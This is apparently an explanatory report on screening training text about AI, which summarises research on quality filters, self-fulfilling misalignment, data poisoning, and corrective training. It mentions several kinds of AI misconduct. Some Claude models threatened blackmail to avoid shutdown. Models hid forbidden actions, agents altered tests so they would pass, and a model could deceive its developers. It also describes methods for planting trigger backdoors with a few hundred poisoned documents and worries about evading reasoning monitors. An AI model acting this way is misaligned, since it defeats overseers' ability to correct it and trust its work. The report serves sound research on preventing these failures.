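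*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) also used human grades to choose a model labeller, and found that the choice depends on how one measures agreement. Google's Gemma 3 often gave documents grades that differed from the human ones, but it ranked them much as people did. Its grades are therefore good enough for keeping the top tenth of a corpus, but not for keeping every document that scores at least 3.

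A single quality score also has limits, however good the labels are. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) tested quality measures on the smaller datasets that developers use for later training, and concluded that a quality score can't replace knowing how closely a dataset matches the subject the model needs to learn.

### Do people's preferences predict better models?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested whether a filter that agrees with people produces a better model, as it should if human judgment is the standard. As part of a project comparing many ways of filtering the same web text, they trained a model of the same size in the same way on each filtered corpus. They scored each model by its average over 22 tests, scaled so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant a perfect result.

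Sixteen AI graduate students and professors volunteered to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labelled each document, and the majority decided its label. Pairs of labellers agreed 71% of the time on average. If all the labellers called the same share of documents good, their kappa was at most 0.42, which is lower than most of the figures for relevance judgments in web search.

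Li and colleagues then measured how well each filter separated the good documents from the bad. Their measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. A filter that assigns scores at random gets 50%.

AskLLM, a filter that prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training, had the highest agreement with human judgments, at about 82%. The model trained on its selections scored about 28.5, while several filters built with fastText, a much simpler program that classifies text by its words and short phrases, produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters had about the same level of human agreement, roughly 73%, so that measure did not help distinguish them.

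Results on individual tests were no clearer. Filters that matched human judgments more closely seemed to produce slightly better models on one set of questions and worse ones on another. In both cases, agreement with people explained less than 30% of the variation between models.

The winning fastText filter was trained on about 200,000 positive examples and as many ordinary web pages. The positive examples were instructions paired with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Human taste therefore influenced the filter through Reddit users who voted for clear explanations, probably without thinking about training data. In a test with larger models, these examples led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia.

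Li and colleagues also tried selecting pages by PageRank, a measure of how prominently other pages link to them. Links help search engines find trustworthy sources, but the model trained on pages selected this way scored 26.1, lower than the 27.5 they got without such a filter.

Li and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that human curators choose text that is too uniform. The volunteers' task also differed from a search rater's. Their instructions included a clumsy article about the pros and cons of travel books as an example of a good document. A search rater would probably mark that article down for saying nothing original, but a model might still learn some ordinary English from it.

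The experiment is limited evidence against human review because nobody trained a filter on the volunteers' labels or built a corpus from documents that people had chosen. AskLLM may have done badly for reasons unrelated to its agreement with people. The models were also small, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the team could not fully explore how much scores vary between training runs.

The tests also measured general ability, so a filter could let in thousands of pages with dangerous medical advice and still produce a model that scored well on reading comprehension. The result is a good reason not to expect human grading to raise a model's test scores, but it provides little evidence about whether people could reduce particular harms.

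### What people catch by looking

People have been more useful at noticing when a corpus is badly flawed. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers inspected samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. They usually looked at 100 lines from each and marked text that was in the wrong language, wrongly translated or not language at all.

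In 87 of the collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 the volunteers found no correct sentences. Much of the text labelled as Hawaiian in one dataset was actually Twi, a language of Ghana. The team also checked the language labels in a sixth dataset, where a collection labelled as Zambian sign language consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves.

Developers had missed these faults partly because they mostly tested their datasets on widely used languages. In a dataset called mC4, an average of 72% of the sampled text was correct when every language counted equally, but 93% was correct when languages counted in proportion to their size, because the text in English and a few other large languages was mostly correct. An overall average can therefore hide a problem confined to a small part of a corpus, and text about AI is also a small part of most corpora.

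The inspection didn't take long. A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though someone who didn't know a language might need two hours with dictionaries and web searches. On a dataset of translations, people who didn't speak the language agreed with fluent speakers 79% of the time about whether a sentence pair was correct. The samples were too small to give precise error rates, and the team chose to focus on smaller languages, so the results don't describe the datasets as a whole.

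Software was a poor substitute for human review. Cleaning the worst collections of translations with a stronger language detector raised the typical share of correct text from 14% to 44%, but also threw out more than three quarters of the good sentences.

Kreutzer and colleagues found some connection between human judgments of text and how well a model worked. Across 21 languages, the share of text that people judged correct had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the quality of a translation system trained on similar data (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation was stronger for the amount of data, at 0.66, and strongest for an estimate of the total number of good sentences, at 0.73.

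This is compatible with the *DataComp-LM* result. Li and colleagues asked people to judge English documents after rule-based filtering and deduplication had removed most of the obvious rubbish. People can easily tell Twi from Hawaiian with a dictionary, but nobody has much experience judging which of two readable web pages is better for training a model.

### Filtering by subject

A curator may also want to remove text on a particular subject, even if it is accurate and well written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it, and compared what the models knew.

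Their filter had two steps. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on dangerous topics. Documents with at least two of these terms went on to closer review. They made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage, which contained more scientific text. The rest stayed in the corpus without further checks.

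In a test that included ordinary web documents, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. The second stage was meant to clear the harmless ones, and it also used a model, a small classifier called ModernBERT. Human experts contributed indirectly, by assembling the scientific papers that served as the classifier's most reliable examples. Llama models rewrote some of those papers as lectures, exams and articles, and labelled about 75,000 web documents, so that the classifier would also recognise dangerous material outside scientific journals.

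O'Brien and colleagues tested the model's dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions and with a harder version in which the model couldn't see the options side by side. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either. They also averaged the model's scores on four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, harder version | General ability |
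|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, filtering lowered the models' scores to about what guessing would produce. General ability barely changed when the term list was used alone. It rose slightly when the classifier was added to keep harmless documents the list had flagged, but most of the rise came from a test of predicting a passage's last word, so the rise may not mean much. Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

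The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, so the filter would not protect a model that can search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology, hoping a model would learn the wrong facts. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often made the filtered models better at answering the questions. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, and that documents written one at a time did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. Adding helpful text to a corpus may therefore be harder than removing harmful text, at least when the aim is to suppress knowledge.

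Filtering by a list of terms suits biology because words like "filovirus" and "T4 DNA ligase" rarely appear in text about other subjects. A list would be less selective for a subject that people discuss in everyday words. The experiment also measured factual knowledge, which may be easier to remove than an attitude or habit that a model could learn from many unrelated documents.

Even with a good classifier, someone has to decide how many harmless documents to discard. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for removal at a probability of just over 1% that a document was dangerous, which cut about 5% of the documents in the final stage. A threshold of 50% would have cut only 2%. *LittleLearner* shows how much suitable text a cautious filter can discard. Its filter was meant to keep only text suitable for children up to about age 11. In tests, it excluded nearly everything more advanced,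 but it also discarded more than half of the suitable documents.

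## Whether text about AI is a high-stakes topic for training

O'Brien and colleagues discarded some harmless documents to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. The danger in text about AI is less obvious, because most of it is news, fiction, marketing and research that is harmless to readers. The concern is that a model could learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

### How descriptions of AI could shape an AI

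During training, a model may have to predict what a ship's computer in a story does when the crew plans to switch it off, and in a lot of science fiction the computer fights back. When developers later give the finished model an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", its response may draw on those stories and on articles predicting that AI systems will deceive their makers.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this problem "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), an essay posted under Turner's online name. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users don't want. Turner has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

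The argument for extra scrutiny depends on how far a flaw could spread. A story about a murderous robot does most readers no harm, so it wouldn't normally count as YMYL. But if training on the story changes how a model behaves, the change affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of the story.

False text about medicine or AI could reach every user of a model trained on it, but false text about AI could affect a wider range of tasks. A wrong painkiller dose affects answers about that painkiller, while a wrong idea of how an AI behaves could affect what the model does in tasks unrelated to AI, such as managing someone's email or editing a company's code.

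### An experiment with four corpora

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers say the work was inspired by Turner's essay and by earlier essays from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writer janus. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from the DataComp-LM project.

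The first model was trained on this corpus unfiltered. For the second, software removed documents containing any of a long list of terms, such as "OpenAI", "large language model" and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The filtering removed about 9% of the main corpus, which the software replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.

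For the other two models, Tice and colleagues kept the original text and added documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. Language models had written about 15 million of these documents, including research papers, news articles, lectures and stories. The AI behaves badly in the documents added to one corpus and well in those added to the other. The additions made up about 1% of each corpus.

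To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, essays and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so it could use them to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

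All four models then went through the same later training, first on about 2.2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The figures from after this training are for prompts that didn't tell the model to be helpful or honest.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions, before later training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
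|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems chose the bad action far less often than the other models, and it still had an advantage after later training. It also did well on the textbook questions, so it hadn't just memorised the right answers to particular dilemmas.

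The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% may reflect confusion more than a tendency to misbehave. The model trained on the untouched corpus also most strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this bias pushes the model's score towards 50% and could explain part of the gap between it and the model trained on little text about AI.

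In the third row, documents about bad behaviour made the model slightly worse at first, but after later training it surprisingly did better than the model trained on the untouched corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which could make the behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

Timing also mattered. When the team added documents about bad behaviour only in the last 1% of the initial training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time, and 46% of the time after later training. A curator who checks only the main web corpus could therefore miss the most influential text. The final stages use much less text, though, so people could check a larger share of it.

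### Removing text compared with adding it

Adding text about good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both gave little extra benefit. Before later training, the model trained on the filtered corpus plus the good examples chose the bad action 4% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus the same examples. After later training, the unfiltered version did slightly better, choosing the bad action 13% of the time compared with 16% for the filtered version.

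One likely reason is that the filtered model has read almost nothing about AI but still has to respond when a prompt tells it that it is one. On a separate personality test, its answers were closer to random guessing, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples late in training reduced the rate of bad choices to 1%, which rose to 15% after further training. That final rate is nearly as good as the 13% achieved by adding about ten times as much text throughout training. A developer could also add the examples to an existing model without retraining it from the start.

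However, the good examples closely resembled the test. Both concerned dilemmas that AI safety researchers discuss, such as whether to resist a shutdown, and the textbook questions covered similar topics. When the team instead used fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the results were much worse. The stories may have contained too little about how the AI behaved, or a small model may not have been able to apply their lessons to high-stakes choices.

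Other models got similarly low scores on this test without the team's special documents. The Allen Institute's Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models of about the same size chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time after their own later training. They differ from the experimental models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why they did well.

The good examples may also have made the model less capable. Its average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only in the later stages. With examples throughout, its score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of these differences could be chance. If the four-point drop in the average is real, a commercial developer would probably consider it serious.

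In the test, the models chose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over hours of work with access to real accounts and files. These small models couldn't do that kind of work. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI behaviour, but it doesn't show how much such text affects what a capable model does at work.

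### How many documents it takes to plant a trigger

An attacker might need to plant surprisingly little harmful text in a corpus to affect a model trained on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever they encountered a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

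The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. Most people had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

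A trigger phrase is a special case because it appears nowhere else in the corpus. The poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what follows the phrase, and they all show the same thing. Billions of ordinary documents add no conflicting evidence, which helps explain why the size of the corpus made so little difference. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 stories about treacherous robots could turn a model against its users.

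A training corpus already contains many documents about AI, so a few more change the overall mix very little. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents in which an AI faces a hard choice, and the AI behaves badly in half of them. Another 250 documents about bad behaviour would raise the share from 50% to about 50.01%. This shows why a number that works for a trigger can't be applied to a common subject, though it isn't a forecast, because models don't simply count documents.

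The two experiments also used very different amounts of text. Even the late additions in *Alignment Pretraining* came to about 500 million tokens, around 1,200 times as much as the 250 poisoned documents. A smaller amount might have been enough to change the model's behaviour, because scores often settled early in the stage when the team added the documents.

A seeding campaign would be more likely to work on a subject that few other documents discuss. If a company announced a new model under an invented name, a few hundred pages claiming that this model always lies to auditors might be most of what a corpus contained about it. This is closer to the trigger case, though a later model would also have to connect the name with itself before the claim could affect its behaviour.

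A medical study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 bears more directly on false beliefs. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, and his colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus, by adding medical misinformation written by AI. Corrupting just 0.001% of the training data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely. That share is still tiny, though it is about six times the share in the trigger experiment.

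Common tests of medical knowledge failed to detect the poisoned models. Oermann's team also built software that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A similar check for AI behaviour would be much harder to build, because no database can list how an AI should act in every situation.

Neither experiment settles what would happen in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their triggers would still work after realistic later training. When they planted a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened it.

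### What later training can repair

A common objection to screening text about AI is that some bad stories in the main corpus hardly matter if later training reliably teaches a model how to behave.

Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. In one of its tests, an AI agent reads a fictional company's emails and discovers that an employee who is about to shut the agent down is having an affair. Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behaviour and ways to stop it.

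They concluded that the main cause was a gap in later training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and rarely showed Claude using tools on its own. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AI characters from the original corpus. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since later training may have linked good behaviour to the name more than to AI systems in general.

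Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another, quite different set of examples consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a broader set of checks. The researchers warn that training on cases close to a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, which makes the test less useful for detecting that problem.

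They also tried adding documents, as *Alignment Pretraining* did, but trained the model on them after the main corpus and before the later training. Some documents discussed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, and others were stories about admirable AI characters. Together, the documents cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage in which developers reward a model for good responses.

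Fiction helped in this experiment but failed in the earlier one. Anthropic's models were far more capable than the earlier ones, and its stories described the characters' reasoning in detail. In many of the earlier stories, the AI was a minor character. Either difference could explain why the results differed. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

These results support the theory behind self-fulfilling misalignment but weaken the case for screening the web. If a few tens of millions of tokens can correct a model's expectations about AI, a developer may not need to inspect every story about robots in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The researchers also didn't train a new model on a corpus without science fiction, so their view that such stories caused the problem is still a guess.

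Later training has limits, however, because the text a model reads beforehand can affect what it learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of intended values, then put them through identical training on good behaviour. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had read first.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Recent Claude models had tried to hide forbidden actions and had attacked real computer systems. Developers can't write examples for every situation a model will meet, and in the situations they miss, what the model learned from the original corpus may still affect its behaviour.

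### Harm from text on other subjects

Text on subjects other than AI can also change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models extra training on conversations containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. Every model began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One that had earlier been trained on text about well-behaved AI systems recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

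In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed a subtler case. A model learned harmless personal facts, such as a person's favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as him. A reviewer could have read every example without finding anything objectionable.

Both cases involved concentrated extra training, and the same text would probably have less effect if scattered through a huge web corpus. Still, the cases are a problem for any standard based on subject matter, because a curator could check every document about AI and miss text about soup or skydiving that changes how the model behaves.

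### Why models need to know about AI failures

People increasingly use AI systems to supervise and study other AI systems. If a manager asks a model to check whether a coding agent fixed a program, the model might not check whether the agent just altered the tests to make them pass if its training data included nothing about this kind of cheating. A model that advises a government on AI rules would be similarly limited if curators had removed reports of real accidents from its training data.

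The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed a lot of this knowledge. For example, it flagged a news report on a public hearing about military AI and an article advising developers on which kinds of AI to avoid. A passing remark about conflict between intelligent species was enough for it to flag a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Tice and colleagues made the filter broad to test the effect of removing nearly everything, and they don't recommend it for commercial models.

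Their best results came from documents that described possible failures. In many of them, an AI considers deceiving its developers, the text explains why this might seem attractive, and the AI decides against it. A curator who dropped every document that mentions deception would lose these as well.

Knowledge of failures may also help a model learn from correction. If a model's training text never mentions that an agent can cheat on a test, the model may not recognise cheating as wrong when imperfect training rewards it. These experiments did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the surprising result that a model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout initial training behaved better after later training.

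Google's approach to YMYL pages would be a poor guide for judging training text about AI, because it focuses on whether a page is accurate and its author trustworthy. An expert's careful report of an AI system lying to its developers would get an excellent grade. If the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment is right, that report could still teach a model that AI systems lie, perhaps more effectively than a badly written story would. A clumsy but kind story about a robot might do some good even if it got a low grade.

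Some accurate text may be worth removing from training data. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. More accurate documents would be more useful for evading the monitor, so a curator would have to exclude them for their content, even if their authors were reliable.

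## What a stricter standard for text about AI would look like

Curators applying a stricter standard to text about AI would have to judge both whether a reader could rely on each document and what a model might learn from it. Google's manual helps only with reliability. No developer seems to have published a procedure that covers both, although researchers have tried several parts separately.

### A possible procedure

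Software would first find the documents that describe AI systems. It would then sort them by kind, such as research, news, fiction, forum posts and marketing, and estimate how each might affect a model. A language model would score each document against a written standard. People would read the borderline cases and any document likely to have unusual influence. The curator would then keep each document, reduce its share of the training data, label it or drop it.

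| Step | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Find text about AI | Word lists | A detector precise enough for a commercial corpus |
| Sort by kind and effect | Sorting web pages by topic; predicting the effect of small training sets | Predicting the effect of a single web page |
| Score against a written standard | Scoring pages for educational value | Scoring text about AI for reliability and effect |
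| Send some cases to people | Inspecting small samples | Routine review of borderline and influential documents |
| Keep, down-weight, label or drop | Dropping text about AI; all four for other text | Choosing among the four for each document about AI |

The word lists come from *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment that removed most text about AI from a corpus. Tice and colleagues dropped any document that contained one of 151 general AI terms or the name of one of nine AI companies or 29 AI safety organisations. The list included "transformer", a type of neural network, so the filter would probably have removed pages about electrical transformers too. It also dropped any document that contained both "robot" and "goals", which would include a report on a robot football match.

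The team checked the lists on 529 documents they had labelled by hand. In 230 of these, an AI or another non-human intelligence came into conflict with people. They wanted to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the corpus, and accepted many false alarms to do so.

A second check can recover some of the harmless documents. In the biology experiment, a classifier's second check nearly halved the number of documents removed from the final training stage. O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on a similar amount of science. A curator of text about AI could likewise replace removed documents with harmless articles about AI.

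Human reviewers would need to see more than the documents with borderline scores. A document can affect the model more than others do because the curator repeats it several times, because it appears near the end of training, or because little else in the corpus describes the same AI system. Reviewers should see such documents even when the software scores them with high confidence. They should also see similar documents from one source together, since each page of a campaign to seed the corpus may look acceptable by itself.

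Dropping a document is the simplest response, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on shaping a model's character from the start of training, summarises several others. One project it describes, SafeLM, rewrote unsafe web pages as safer narratives and put a special marker on harmful text. A model trained this way can learn to associate the marker with harmful text, and developers can then steer the model away from such text during use. Other researchers have filtered individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents.

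Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples to text about AI, putting existing discussion of misbehaviour into context, and removing only the most harmful material. They haven't tested this combination. Putting a news story about a deceptive chatbot into context could mean adding a paragraph that explains why the chatbot's behaviour was wrong. The story's author might reasonably object to the addition.

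### E-E-A-T on four documents

Google's four criteria give very different results for different kinds of text about AI, such as these four invented documents: a research paper reporting that a chatbot lied to its testers, an anonymous forum post in which a programmer says an AI agent deleted her files, a company's announcement of its "safest model yet", and a novel in which a ship's computer betrays the crew.

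| | Research paper | Forum post | Company announcement | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | High, because the authors ran the tests | High if the story is true | High, because the company built the model | None, since no such computer exists |
| Expertise | Usually high | Unknown | High | In storytelling |
| Authoritativeness | Depends on the authors' standing | None | The official source on the product | Literary reputation only |
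| Trust | High if others can check the data | Depends on evidence such as logs | Low where the company praises itself | Few factual claims to check |

The criteria work best on the research paper, because a reviewer can look up the authors, read the method and see whether other researchers got the same result. Formal credentials are still an imperfect guide, since the field is young and some of its influential writers have no academic position.

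The forum post is harder to judge. Google accepts a username as identification on a forum and doesn't count a missing reputation against an ordinary person. That is fair to the programmer, but someone running a seeding campaign could invent a hundred programmers with similar complaints. Requiring a real name and a reputation would stop some of these fakes but would also exclude valuable writing. The pseudonymous writer janus, whose essays helped inspire *Alignment Pretraining*, might well have failed such a test.

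A company announcing its own model is the best source on the model's price and release date, but a poor one on whether the model is safe, because it has the same conflict of interest as any manufacturer reviewing its own product. A curator could score the factual details separately from the praise. With a single score for the whole announcement, the curator would have to either keep the praise or discard the facts.

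E-E-A-T is not a useful standard for novels. A brilliant novel would get a high grade, but if stories do teach models how an AI behaves, a convincing portrait of a treacherous computer might do more harm than a clumsy one. A curator of fiction would need to ask other questions, such as how the AI character reasons and whether the story presents betrayal as what any intelligent machine would do. These questions are about the content of a work of art, and reviewers with different tastes would answer them differently.

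Expert consensus is a weaker guide for text about AI than for text about medicine, because experts disagree about the risks of AI far more than doctors disagree about the dose of a painkiller. A curator who required text to agree with experts would first have to choose among academics, company staff and outside critics, and that choice would largely determine which forecasts stayed in the training data.

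Narrower requirements would avoid some of this trouble. Reviewers could check whether a document correctly reports what a system did, gives evidence, and separates forecasts from established facts. They would also need to consider its date, because an accurate account of what language models could not do in 2022 is misleading about current ones. Labeling the document with its year would fix this without removing any text.

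### Why accuracy and effect need separate scores

If accurate reports of AI misbehaviour can teach a model to misbehave, serious writing may often pose this risk. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), most actual examples of chatbots in training text show them behaving well, but expert discussion focuses on how easily people can trick them into breaking their rules. Writing about future superintelligent systems focuses even more on misalignment. A curator who favoured expert sources could therefore give a model a more negative picture of AI.

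Training on false text can have a good effect. The documents that worked best in *Alignment Pretraining* included news articles and research papers that a fact-checker would have rejected because they described AI systems that never existed.

A curator still shouldn't accept every falsehood that flatters AI. If a corpus contained thousands of fake news reports in which AI systems never make mistakes, a model trained on it might become too trusting when asked to check another system's work. Presenting invented examples as fiction, or labelling them as invented, would reduce the risk of teaching false facts. It is uncertain whether they would work as well in that form, because results with stories have been mixed so far.

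With separate scores for accuracy and effect, a curator might keep an accurate report with a possibly bad effect and add some context. The curator could easily drop an inaccurate page with a bad effect, such as a hoax about a chatbot that murdered its owner. But someone would have to predict the effect, which is much harder than checking a fact.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can predict whether training data will make a model behave worse. They gave 17 models extra training on datasets from a collection of 32, some harmless and some containing bad behaviour, and measured whether the training increased any of 16 failings, such as deception or flattery. Forecasters had to predict the outcome from the data before seeing the trained model.

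Leading language models did poorly when the team simply asked them for a forecast. Given one case where a failing increased and one where it didn't, they gave the higher probability to the right case 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the datasets were hard to judge by eye because the team had kept only bad examples that a safety monitor missed.

A more elaborate system reached 80%. An AI auditor samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns. A language model then scores how consistently the data encourage each failing, and the highest of these scores is used as a measure of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. For each failing, a simple statistical model combines its score and the highest score with how often the failing usually appears and how prone the model was to it before training on the data.

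Chen and colleagues also used the scores to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In most cases, models trained on the remaining conversations did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but they showed little advantage in open-ended conversations. The researchers say forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide curation in practice.

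Predicting the effect of a web page would be even harder, because it is one of billions, whereas each of these datasets was small and was all the models trained on during that stage. For now, a score for effect would be little more than an informed guess, so it makes more sense to use it to flag documents for a person to review than to delete them automatically.

### What a threshold removes

Even a filter that classifies most documents correctly can remove far more good documents than harmful ones. Suppose a corpus contains 10 million documents about AI, and 100,000 of them (1%) are harmful. If a filter catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it removes 90,000 harmful documents and 495,000 good ones. Only about 15% of the documents it removes are harmful.

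This happens because sound documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If p is the share of documents that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of sound documents that it wrongly flags, then:

harmful share of removals = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

A curator can improve the result by raising the filter's threshold for removing a document, or by checking the flagged documents again. In the table, the filter with the higher threshold catches 70% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The second check confirms 90% of the harmful documents that the first filter flagged and clears 90% of the sound ones it flagged. These figures are invented.

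| Method | Harmful removed | Sound removed | Harmful share of removals | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 90,000 | 495,000 | 15% | 10,000 |
| Stricter test for removal | 70,000 | 99,000 | 41% | 30,000 |
| Original filter, then a second check | 81,000 | 49,500 | 62% | 19,000 |

The second check gives the best balance, but the calculation assumes that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably misjudge many of the same documents. A human reviewer's mistakes might be more independent, but reviewing 585,000 flagged documents would take a great deal of work.

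A filter can also look much better in testing than it will in use. Of the 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labelled, 43% belonged to the group they most wanted to catch. If 43% of a corpus were harmful, about 93% of the documents the hypothetical filter removed would be harmful, compared with 15% if 1% of the corpus were harmful. Curators therefore need to test a filter on a random sample of the corpus as well as on difficult cases.

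The effect of losing sound documents depends on which ones are lost. Losing 5% of them at random would probably make little difference, and the harmful share of the corpus would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. But the filter's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose 300,000 of the sound documents are news reports critical of AI companies, and the filter wrongly flags 40% of them because they contain words like "deceived" and "dangerous". The corpus would lose 120,000 of these reports, and the overall error rate could still be 5%.

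### Whose writing a filter favours

A filter can also treat writers unequally without anyone intending it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description. The classifier had learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and articles popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

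Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. After adjusting for the other factors, articles from an entirely urban county scored about seven percentage points higher than those from an entirely rural one, and a doubling of local home values added about one point. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only about 14% of the variation in scores. But a curator applies the same filter to billions of pages, so even a small preference can change the mix of text that is kept.

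The classifier was also poor at recognising reliable writing. Gururangan and colleagues compared about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference in the classifier's scores. On a set of English exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the essay's grade did. Opinion pieces in the school newspapers scored about five percentage points lower if they used words such as "I" or "you".

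That last result points to a risk for text about AI, because people usually write about their own experience in the first person. A warehouse worker's account of taking orders from scheduling software could score below a consultant's report on the same software, even if the consultant had never visited a warehouse. Newer classifiers learn from different examples and may not share this bias, but each will reflect the choices of whoever selected its examples.

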